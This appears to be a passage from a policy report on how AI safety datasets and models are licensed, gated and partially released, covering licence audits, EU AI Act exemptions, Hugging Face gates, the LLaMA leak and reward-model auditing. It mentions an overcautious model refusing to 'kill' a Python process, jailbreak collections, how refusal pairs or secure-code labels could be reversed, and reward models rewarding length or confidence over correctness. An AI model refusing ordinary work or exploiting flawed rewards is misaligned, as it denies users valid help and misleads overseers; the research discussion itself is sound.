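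The other 87,639 chains had a known licence for the dataset, model and application, and the researchers used these to measure how often each kind of term survives. Permissive labels lasted from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases. Every category with stronger obligations, such as non-commercial or share-alike terms, lasted in fewer than 7%. Even that figure may be too high, because an application can match the dataset's label by coincidence after the model in between has lost it.

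Machine-learning licences, the category that includes RAIL and Meta's Llama licence, were kept in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of steps from model to application. The code-writing model StarCoder has a licence of this kind, but of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence, 314 did not keep its licence category. Non-commercial terms can also be lost. One application uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a CC BY-NC model, but declares no licence, so a business that copies the application gets no warning of the non-commercial restriction.

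Copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms, had the opposite pattern. They survived only 0.9% of steps from dataset to model but 39.0% of steps from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues point out that these licences come from software, where programmers have had tools for checking them for decades. Programmers have no comparable tool to alert them that a model's licence forbids surveillance. This suggests that much of the loss of licence terms comes from ignorance or missing tools, and that better tools could prevent some of it.

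In a larger 2025 audit, the group checked whether linked licences contradict each other. They found conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%). In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications kept a machine-learning licence, and 6.7% kept a non-commercial one. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that developers could have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their application, so the conflicts again look more like carelessness than defiance.

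The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they applied the European Union's licence compatibility rules to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%, and under the rules from an earlier academic study it was 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those rules miss the special duties in machine-learning licences, and they are probably right that older rules overlook use restrictions. But most of the measured non-compliance still depends on one interpretation of licences that courts have rarely examined.

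A new model may also have a different licence from the model it was built from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of parent models with those of their offspring. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 cases. The changes were mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive and copyleft ones. Models under the Gemma licence often had offspring labelled Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Gemma's use restrictions. Some offspring of CC BY-NC models were labelled MIT, which allows sale. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

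About 85% of derived models kept their parent's licence, which seems much better than the figures for applications, but we can infer little from this about how often restrictive terms are kept. Most of the licences reported for models on Hugging Face are Apache-2.0 or MIT, and permissive licences are easy to keep.

#### What the audits can and cannot measure

All three studies tracked licence labels rather than legal texts. A missing label does not prove a breach or cancel the original terms, which the rights holder can still enforce. A programmer may put an MIT licence on their own code and include the model's licence in a separate file. Many programs also contain only an instruction to download a model from Hugging Face, where its licence is still displayed. The low survival rates are good evidence that later users do not see the restrictions, but weaker evidence that anyone has broken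 them.

The July 2026 study could trace only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data, and its authors do not know whether developers who disclose their data are more or less careful than others. They also counted the label "other" as no licence. Some developers use that label for terms they wrote themselves, as a safety team might, so the study may have counted some deliberate restrictions as missing licences.

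None of the studies measured misuse. The most likely harm from lost licence labels is that honest programmers will break restrictions they never saw. Someone who wants a model without safeguards would ignore a restriction even if every copy displayed it.

### Do licences still bind large firms?

Defenders of licences can accept all this and reply that the important users are large companies. A company has money to lose, lawyers who read terms, and a reputation that public criticism can damage. If licences restrain the firms that reach millions of people, it matters less that hobbyists ignore them. Published licences may also set norms by showing what responsible developers consider unacceptable.

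Courts give licences some force. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a court in Milan held that a distributor who ignored the conditions of a permissive software licence retroactively lost the licence's protection, so its commercial distribution was an infringement. Companies also react to changed terms. After the makers of Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, adopted a new licence, more than 140 companies backed an alternative version within six weeks. These companies paid attention to the licence, but they responded by looking for a way around it.

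The law is less certain when a company only trains on the data. In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use and did not need the authors' permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Other US courts have reached different conclusions about fair use. If training on a safety dataset is fair use, a developer cannot rely on copyright alone to stop a company from training on a lawful copy. A contract could still forbid training, but it generally binds only people who accepted it, which usually excludes someone who got the file from a friend.

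Some evidence suggests that large organisations handle licences poorly. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether artefacts labelled with permissive licences included the required licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models. Major organisations on Hugging Face did no better, with only 1.5% of their artefacts meeting both requirements, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub.

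This is a weak test of the defenders' claim, because an organisation can be careless with the paperwork for its own releases and still obey another developer's ban on surveillance. None of these audits can detect what a company does with a dataset on its own servers. The result does undercut the assumption that larger organisations are more careful. The claim that licences restrain large firms remains plausible but largely untested.

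Machine-learning licences made up 19.0% of the model licences in the 2025 audit but 0.2% of the licences in application repositories. Many people who publish models now think it normal to list forbidden uses, but programmers who build on those models rarely repeat the list. AI2 had hoped its approach would spread further, and its general counsel, Jennifer Dumas, told GeekWire in *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* that she would love others to adapt the licence to their own values. AI2 stopped using the licence for Dolma the following year, which cannot have encouraged others to adopt it.

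A licence therefore works best on people who want to follow the rules or have something to lose. It can give a company's lawyers a reason to refuse a project, and it gives the developer grounds to object. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need more protection to add contractual terms or gated access.

### Research-only licences under the EU's AI Act

The choice of licence can also affect a developer's legal duties in the EU. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Exempt developers based outside the EU also do not need to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply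 to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence that limits use to research or non-commercial purposes does not meet the AI Act's requirement of a "free and open-source licence" (full text reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines the same way in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* The Commission is more lenient towards restrictions aimed at safety.

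| Condition in the licence or release | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Credit to the original developer | Yes |
| Same or comparable terms for derivatives | Yes |
| Non-commercial or research-only use | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if proportionate and non-discriminatory |
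| Checks on users' identity for safety or security | Yes, if they do not discriminate unfairly |

By these rules, AI2's medium-risk and high-risk licences would not qualify for the exemption, because both forbid sharing the artefact. The low-risk licence has a better chance, though the Commission might ask whether each forbidden use poses a significant enough risk. Requiring users' personal data could also rule out the exemption, because the Commission treats this as a form of payment. It makes an exception if the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially.

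The exemption, and therefore the choice of licence, matters mainly to developers who train and release a large aligned model of their own. The rules cover models, so a dataset released by itself falls outside them. A reward model that only produces scores would probably fall outside too, since the Commission's working test covers models that generate text, speech, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ computing operations to train. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model normally takes on duties under the rules only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computing, and the Commission says few modifications reach that level.

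*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, notes that the Act also has exemptions for models developed for research, which may help academic developers. The exemptions depend on why the developer made the model, so a company cannot obtain them simply by putting a research-only licence on a commercial product.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. A developer who wants both the exemption and some protection against misuse therefore has a reason to forbid specific dangerous uses instead of limiting the model to research. Terms that forbid specific uses are also the ones that application developers most often drop.

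## Gated downloads of datasets and weights

A contract generally binds only the people who accepted it, and the licence audits suggest that many users never see the terms. A gated download requires users to log in, give some details and accept the terms before they can download anything, and it gives the developer a list of who did so. Once the files are on a user's own computer, the gate no longer affects what the user does with them.

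### From request to download

Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing open models, so its gate is the one most users encounter. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains how the gate works, and its *Gated datasets* sets out nearly identical rules for data. Models and datasets are ungated by default. If the developer turns on access requests, anyone can still find the page, but only approved users can open the files.

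A user needs a Hugging Face account and must request access in a web browser. The request shares their username and email address with the developer, who can add fields to the request form, such as text boxes, checkboxes, dates, a list of countries and menus. Hugging Face's sample form asks for the user's company, country and purpose (research, education or other), and has a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only.

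By default, approval is automatic and the user gets the files at once. If the developer chooses manual approval, the request waits until someone accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot apply again. The developer can also screen people elsewhere and use a program to send the decisions to Hugging Face. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2, taking applications on its own website.

Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so each researcher in a laboratory needs separate approval. This is awkward for universities that keep a single copy of a model on a shared cluster. According to VUB's *Public datasets*, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel who want to use the cluster's copies of Llama or Gemma must first confirm in writing that they have accepted the licence and that the copyright holder has approved them.

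The developer can download a report with each applicant's username, displayed name, email address, request time and status. The report does not show whether an approved person ever downloaded the files. The developer can block anyone at any time without notice, even after automatic approval. A blocked person cannot download the files again or get a newer version, but they keep any copy they already have.

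| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Someone controls an account | Who that person is |
| Sharing an email address | The developer has an address for the account | The user's real name and employer, unless the address reveals them |
| Filling in extra fields | The user gave these answers | Whether the answers are true |
| Accepting the terms | The account holder agreed to them | Whether the user read them or will follow them |
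| Manual approval | A reviewer saw no reason to refuse | Anything the reviewer did not check |
| Blocking a user | The account can no longer download | What happens to existing copies |

Automatic approval therefore shows little more than that the applicant has an account and an email address. A person who enters a false name and purpose gets the files as quickly as an honest researcher. Manual approval can show more, but only if the reviewer checks something outside the form. Hugging Face's demonstration gate, *My-Gated-Model*, requires applicants to hold a certificate in research training, but this would exclude untrained applicants only if the developer asked to see the certificate. Some AI laboratories go further and check users' identities.

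Developers can also block users in the European Union, for example because a model's licence forbids distribution there. Hugging Face does this by IP address, which may not match the user's location.

Grouping several artefacts behind one gate creates another weakness. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a feature for paying organisations, one approved request gives a user access to every model and dataset in a collection, including any the organisation adds later. Someone approved for a mild set of test questions would automatically get access to a more dangerous dataset added the following year, so developers should keep such datasets out of the collection.

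### The Allen Institute's safety datasets

In June 2024, Ai2 released two large safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Researchers badly needed such data. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, the leading developers all kept their safety training data closed, even when they published their models' weights.

WildJailbreak has 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Its makers collected jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals, from real conversations with chatbots and combined them to write new disguised requests. The dataset also contains direct harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which are meant to keep a model trained on it from becoming too cautious. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) gives the example of an overcautious model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python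 process, which means stopping a program.

WildGuardMix has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used it to train a filter that detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Placed between users and a model, the filter cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

The filter needed examples of both refusal and compliance to learn what a refusal looks like. The researchers therefore instructed a set of language models to refuse each prompt and then to comply with it. The training data includes 10,551 harmful prompts with both kinds of answer, so it could be reversed to train a model to comply with harmful requests, as easily as any set of preference pairs. However, the answers add little to what a misuser could already generate, because they came from GPT-3.5 and small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most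 of them downloadable.

Ai2 placed few restrictions on downloading these artefacts. Its *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak*, which describes a model trained on the WildJailbreak dataset, states that access is automatic once the user accepts Ai2's Responsible Use Guidelines and completes the form. Rao and colleagues also planned to require users to agree to terms before accessing WildGuardMix.

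The model card also lists the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, which allows someone who passes the gate to share the model with people who have never seen the guidelines. A developer who wants every user to accept the terms must also ban sharing or require anyone who shares the model to bind recipients to the same terms.

### Data-use agreements and material on request

A data-use agreement is a contract about what a recipient may do with data and who else may see it. Shi and colleagues required one for their automatically built preference pairs. A signed agreement names a person who has accepted these terms, and if a university signs, the developer can also complain to the institution. This makes it easier to hold the recipient responsible if a copy leaks, though it doesn't make the file harder to copy.

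Some data-use agreements need only a click. EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, protects some of its human data this way. According to its *Human Data Gateway*, the platform emails the user the agreement with a link. By clicking the link, the user accepts the agreement and proves that they can open that mailbox. This is useful evidence of who the user is if the address belongs to a university, but much weaker evidence if the address comes from a free email service.

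A developer can also divide a dataset by risk and restrict only the most sensitive part. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test a model's knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover related knowledge rather than the most dangerous facts. Sensitive and export-controlled information was removed before the questions were released publicly.

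The project also includes collections of text for experiments in making models forget dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology collection, about 24,500 documents, in their tests. The Center for AI Safety's project page, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists this collection separately from the other text. People can request it through a form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to produce it.

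Applicants must give their name, email address and institutional affiliations, and list every collaborator who may see the data. Academic researchers must also name their principal investigator, the senior scientist responsible for the project. By applying, all applicants agree not to share the documents with anyone outside the list without permission. SecureBio tells applicants to email if they have not received the data within 24 hours.

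This form is more useful than a standard gate because it covers the whole research group and gives SecureBio a senior person to contact. Independent researchers can also use it by entering "N/A" for their affiliation and principal investigator. But an impostor could do the same, and the promise of delivery within a day leaves little time for checks. The project's strongest protection is removing the most sensitive information before release, so that a later leak can't expose it.

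### How common gates are

Gates are rare even for data openly about causing harm. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 collections of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious software. The collections contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts, and several include working malware or jailbreaks that succeed more than 60% of the time. None had a gate or any review of users at first release. None had a takedown policy, and only one had a non-commercial licence.

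Young and Moody recommend gates for collections with a lot of malware, and they put one on their own dataset. Their stake in the practice does not affect their count, which anyone can check. But the review covers a narrow field and excludes general safety datasets such as WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, so it does not show how often developers of safety training data use gates.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Gated models, including Meta's Llama series, made up just over 3.6% of downloads. In 2025, models that required users only to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads, and those that also required them to share information accounted for 1.2%.

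Both shares were zero up to 2022, and Longpre and colleagues describe gating as increasing, although the larger category fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 2.4%. These are shares of downloads, not of models or users. A gate may itself reduce downloads, and many people get a model from someone who has repackaged it. Three groups that specialise in repackaging accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the latest year. Far more people could therefore be using originally gated models than 3.6% suggests.

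Academic conferences encourage safeguards but do not require gated access. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, but it acknowledges that many papers need none of these and requires only a good-faith effort. Authors can answer "N/A" if they believe their work poses no such risk.

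Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) dismissed the question in one sentence of *Towards Spec Learning*, writing that they did not expect a high risk of misuse. Their method turns about 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a language model without changing its weights. They tested it on seven preference datasets, one of which contrasts secure code with vulnerable code. Their answer is reasonable given that the datasets already existed. But someone could reverse the secure-code labels to favor vulnerable code, and the paper shows how few pairs are needed to steer a model. A single paper cannot show how authors usually answer the question.

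### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The best-known gate to fail used manual approval. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, the family of base models on which Alpaca and Beaver were later built, and released it under a non-commercial research licence, which it said would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case.

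On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the anonymous forum 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Torrents let people download a file from one another without a central server, and copies soon spread through AI communities. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

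Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but did not say whether an approved researcher had shared the files or someone had obtained them by deception. It defended its approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also appears to have sent takedown requests to websites with copies. GitHub told one user that Meta considered their copy a copyright infringement, and the copy went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. Takedown requests could not stop the torrent, which works as long as some people share the files.

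In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In their letter, which Hawley's office published with *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they called the leak regrettable but predictable and the protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead. They also accepted that access to full models allows research that closed systems do not.

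The senators complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message impersonating someone's son to get money. LLaMA did this because it was released as a base model, without safety training, so the leak gave the public new capabilities rather than a way around safeguards. The leak's effect on misuse is hard to isolate because other developers soon released open models.

The number of recipients matters as much as the care taken in choosing them, because one person who shares the file is enough to defeat the gate. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $p$ of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is

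$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 50 recipients, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. Real recipients differ and influence each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they show why manual approval suits a specialist dataset for a few dozen laboratories better than a model that thousands of people want. They also support Solaiman's doubts about gated downloads.

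Meta nevertheless continued to gate its models. For most later releases, the gate has served mainly to record acceptance of the licence, and a leak undermines that purpose much less than it undermines secrecy.

### How examples leave a gated dataset

Gated data can also become available elsewhere without anyone leaking a complete file. Developers often build a new dataset by mixing samples from older ones, and the new dataset has its own page, licence and gate, if it has any. For example, Rao and colleagues took 9,491 of WildGuardMix's training prompts from existing safety datasets, including two from Anthropic, and another 1,888 from public collections of real chatbot conversations.

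The same practice can move examples from a gated dataset into an open one. This seems to have happened to gated safety data, but no published audit appears to have measured how much of it is now in open training mixtures. Such an audit would be harder than tracing licence labels, because mixtures may contain only part of a source or reworded versions of it. A developer could compare popular mixtures with its own examples, or add a few distinctive, harmless records to its dataset to make copies easier to recognise.

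Some of this mixing may be deliberate and sensible. A developer that owns a gated dataset can include part of it in an open mixture so that others can reproduce a safely trained model. The gate then restricts access only to the rest of the dataset.

### Deterrence and delay

Defenders of gates can argue that they are worthwhile even though a determined person will get past them. Many people who might misuse a dataset are only curious, and some will not bother to make an account or give an email address. According to Young and Moody, open access removes one of the few obstacles to copying datasets in bulk. A gate also gives the developer a list of recipients. If someone later finds that a dataset has wrong labels, or that an attacker has altered a reward model, the developer can email the people who may have used it.

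The warning is the best supported of these benefits, because the email addresses are in the developer's report, but it reaches only people who downloaded through the gate, not those with second-hand copies. The record can help an investigation, but a false name makes it less useful against the people who matter most. Deterrence is plausible but unmeasured. A fair test would compare misuse of similar datasets with and without gates, but nobody can observe most private misuse.

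The burden on users depends mainly on whether a person must approve each request. An automatic gate requires a few minutes and some personal information. Manual approval can take weeks or never be granted. Biohub, a biology research organisation, warns in its *Request for Research Access* that it may take up to 30 days to review requests to work with restricted biological sequences on its platform.

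Forum posts show what can go wrong with gated models. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao reports that Meta approved access for academic research but the files on Hugging Face stayed locked, apparently because the two approval systems were separate. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, another user had waited "a while" for several Llama models, and someone suggested an ungated version from another source. These are only anecdotes, but the second shows that slow approval can send honest users to copies they can download without giving their names or seeing the terms.

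Education research has better figures on failed requests. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviewed data about students and their learning. Papers described 35 of the datasets as available on request, but the reviewers could not get 17 of them within a month. Twelve owners did not reply, three refused, one took too long, and one had no working email address listed. The review also cites an earlier effort in which researchers requested 249 datasets and received 64.

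Student records raise privacy problems that most safety datasets do not, so requests for them may be refused more often. But most of the failed requests went unanswered, and an AI researcher who has changed jobs can neglect requests just as easily. Requesting access is also harder for independent researchers, who may have nobody to vouch for them even if their project is legitimate, than for students at well-known universities, who can name a supervisor and wait.

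For a general safety dataset such as WildJailbreak, an automatic gate is reasonable because it is little trouble for honest users and the data adds little to what misusers already have. Manual approval is easier to justify for specialist material with few legitimate users, such as the biology documents, if the reviewer contacts the institutions applicants name. The developer also needs to keep someone available to answer requests after the project ends.

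## Releasing a reward model while withholding the model it trained

Gates and licences control a file that the developer has decided to share. In a partial release, the developer usually withholds the most capable model. The published part may be a reward model, a safety classifier (a model that labels text as safe or unsafe), a smaller version of the main model, or the difference between two models' weights.

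### What outsiders can do with each part

A developer makes a weight difference by subtracting a starting model's weights from those of the model trained from it. If a weight is 0.40 in the starting model and 0.43 in the new one, the difference is 0.03. Anyone with the starting model can add the difference back to get the new model, but the difference is useless on its own. Vicuna's developers published the weights of their 2023 chatbot, which was based on LLaMA, in this form because Meta's licence did not allow them to pass on LLaMA itself. This respected the licence, but LLaMA had already leaked, so people without Meta's approval could rebuild Vicuna too.

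A smaller model lets researchers study how a training method changes behaviour, though it may lack some of the full-size model's abilities. A safety classifier can filter any product's requests and answers, and outsiders can test the classifier for mistakes.

A reward model has the widest range of uses. Besides training language models, developers use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers, a method called best-of-N sampling. Outsiders can do all of this with a published reward model, and they can compare it with others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most of the test, the reward model must give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%, with 96.7%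 on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

A reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee good results in training. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work much worse when the reward model and the language model come from different model families. An outsider who downloads a reward model may therefore get less from it than its developer did.

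Outsiders cannot use a reward model to observe the language model it trained. If the developer offers that language model through an API, outsiders can collect its answers and score them, as *PKU-SafeRLHF* did when it used reward and cost models to evaluate both open and hosted systems. They cannot do this if the developer keeps the language model entirely private.

### Auditing a reward model with four answers

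Suppose an auditor downloads a reward model and tests it with the question "If three pens cost £2, how much do 12 pens cost?" The correct answer is £8. The auditor gets four answers from another language model and scores them with the reward model. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "£8." | Yes | 0.9 |
| Two sentences of working, ending in £8 | Yes | 1.6 |
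| Five confident paragraphs, ending in £18 | No | 2.3 |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's £8." | Yes | 0.4 |

Best-of-four sampling would choose the long wrong answer. That answer scores 0.7 higher than the two-sentence answer, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer the wrong answer 67% of the time.

The auditor now knows that the reward model made a mistake, but not why. As *RewardExplainer* (2026) points out, scores alone do not show which features of an answer produced them. The long answer might have scored higher because of its length, its confident tone or something else. The auditor can test this by changing one feature at a time, for example by shortening the wrong answer to two sentences and expanding the two-sentence correct answer to five paragraphs. Suppose the short wrong answer scores 1.0 and the long correct one 2.9. Extra length then adds 1.3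 points whether or not the answer is right, while being correct adds only 0.6. If the same pattern appears across many questions, the auditor has good evidence that the model rewards length more than correctness.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They used school mathematics problems with three kinds of answer: correct (averaging 171 words), correct but padded (477 words) and wrong (184 words). An older model did no better than chance at choosing between right and wrong answers of ordinary length, but often chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. An auditor therefore cannot assume that every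 reward model favours long answers.

Fein and colleagues also tested real reward models on cautious answers like the one in the example. When they added an expression of uncertainty to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores could teach it to sound confident even when it should not.

#### Repairing a downloaded reward model

Having the weights lets outsiders correct a reward model as well as test it. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction, $p$, that represents length. They then removed that direction from each new answer:

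$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Calculating the reward model's score from $h_{\text{new}}$ instead of $h$ reduced the length bias without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same method worked for the bias against uncertainty, but it did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models, neither of which corresponds to a single direction. A user who received only scores from an API could not make this repair.

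Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several misleading features that often occur together, so a language model that can no longer gain reward from one may exploit the others. It cites evidence that two earlier corrections for length more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to prefer a longer answer. An auditor who repairs a reward model should therefore repeat the whole audit.

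#### From the reward model to the withheld model

An audit of the reward model shows what the training encouraged, which is not always what the trained model learned. OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts shows how much the two can differ. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improvement made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the annotators also tended to like longer summaries, and the trained models wrote summaries of the maximum permitted length. An auditor with only the reward model could have predicted these long summaries.

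The auditor could not have predicted whether the summaries would be good. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different penalty for drifting from the starting model. People liked the summaries more after a little training but liked them less after much more training, even though the predicted quality remained high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One of the heavily trained models wrote a garbled, abusive summary of a post about taking up gymnastics. The same reward model can therefore produce a useful language model or a terrible one, depending on how heavily the developer trains against it.

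It is also hard to tell where a reward model's preferences came from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A bias that seems to come from the annotators may therefore come from the base model.

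Even so, public reward models have let outsiders find problems that developers had not reported. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to prompts about values. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, and some scores showed bias towards certain identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. Testing a whole vocabulary takes a huge number of queries, which is much easier with a downloaded model than through a service that charges for or limits requests.

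### What developers have published and kept

OpenAI's summarisation project is the clearest example of publishing a reward model while withholding the best model. The project's code page, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), offers a starting model, a reward model, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 64,832 human comparisons. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) describes a better model with 6.7 billion parameters, "whose weights we are not releasing at this time", and gives no reason for withholding them.

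*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the training method from scratch and published larger models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, that outperformed the one OpenAI had released. Outsiders could therefore reproduce the method without the withheld weights, though this does not show that their models matched the withheld model.

Peking University's Safe RLHF project released its reward model and cost model, and also Beaver, the model trained with them. The reward and cost models went online on 10 July 2023, according to the page histories of PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward* (2023) and PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-v1.0-cost* (2023). PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* demonstrates a later version of the cost model by scoring a friendly reply to "hello" at −9.44, which marks the reply as clearly harmless.

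PKU-Alignment was more careful with its data. Its project page, *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF*, let anyone download 10,000 examples but required an application for the complete set of up to a million pairs. The page gives reproducible research as the purpose of the release but doesn't explain why people had to apply.

NVIDIA has gone furthest towards releasing everything. In 2024 it announced a base model, an instruction-following model and a reward model together (*Nemotron-4 340B*). In March 2026 it released another reward model, which it had built on Alibaba's public Qwen3 and used to train Nemotron 3 Super (*Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603*, 2026). In June 2026 it published base and aligned versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter language model, along with the reward model used in its training.

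Unlike Beaver's, the Ultra reward model is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. According to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026), it reads a conversation and two possible answers, rates each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a six-point scale. Outsiders can supply their own written criteria to have it judge something other than general helpfulness. Running it takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, far more than most auditors have.

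| Release | Published | Kept back or restricted | Reason given for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 2020 | Smaller model, reward model, comparisons | Larger model | None |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Beaver, reward model, cost model, 10,000 examples | Full dataset, on application | None |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Base, aligned and reward models, much of the data | Some private training data | None |
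| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, 2025 | Two safety classifiers | The internal classifier | None |

#### Open safety classifiers

Safety classifiers are the most common form of partial release among large companies. Google built its ShieldGemma classifiers on its downloadable Gemma models, while its more capable Gemini models remain available only as a service. By contrast, Meta released the Llama Guard classifiers alongside its open Llama language models.

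*PKU-SafeRLHF* compared several classifiers on its own dataset of questions and answers. The first Llama Guard caught 59% of the unsafe examples and Llama Guard 2 caught 87%, but the share of safe examples wrongly flagged also rose, from 5.5% to 10.7%. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API, both hosted services, caught only 11% and 5%. The comparison is unfair to them because they mainly detect toxic language, while much of the dataset is politely worded harmful advice. The paper's own classifier caught 94%, partly because it was trained on the same kind of data.

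In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The classifier takes a written policy as input along with the text to be judged, whereas most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules from labelled examples. A gaming forum can therefore write a rule about discussions of cheating and change it later without retraining the classifier.

OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that checks outputs from its image generation, the video generator Sora 2 and other products (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). In some launches, this kind of checking used up to 16% of all computing power. The public gpt-oss-safeguard models are a separate version of the same approach, and they performed about as well as Safety Reasoner on two public tests. Companies that adopt them must write their own policies and pay for the computing.

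#### Stated reasons

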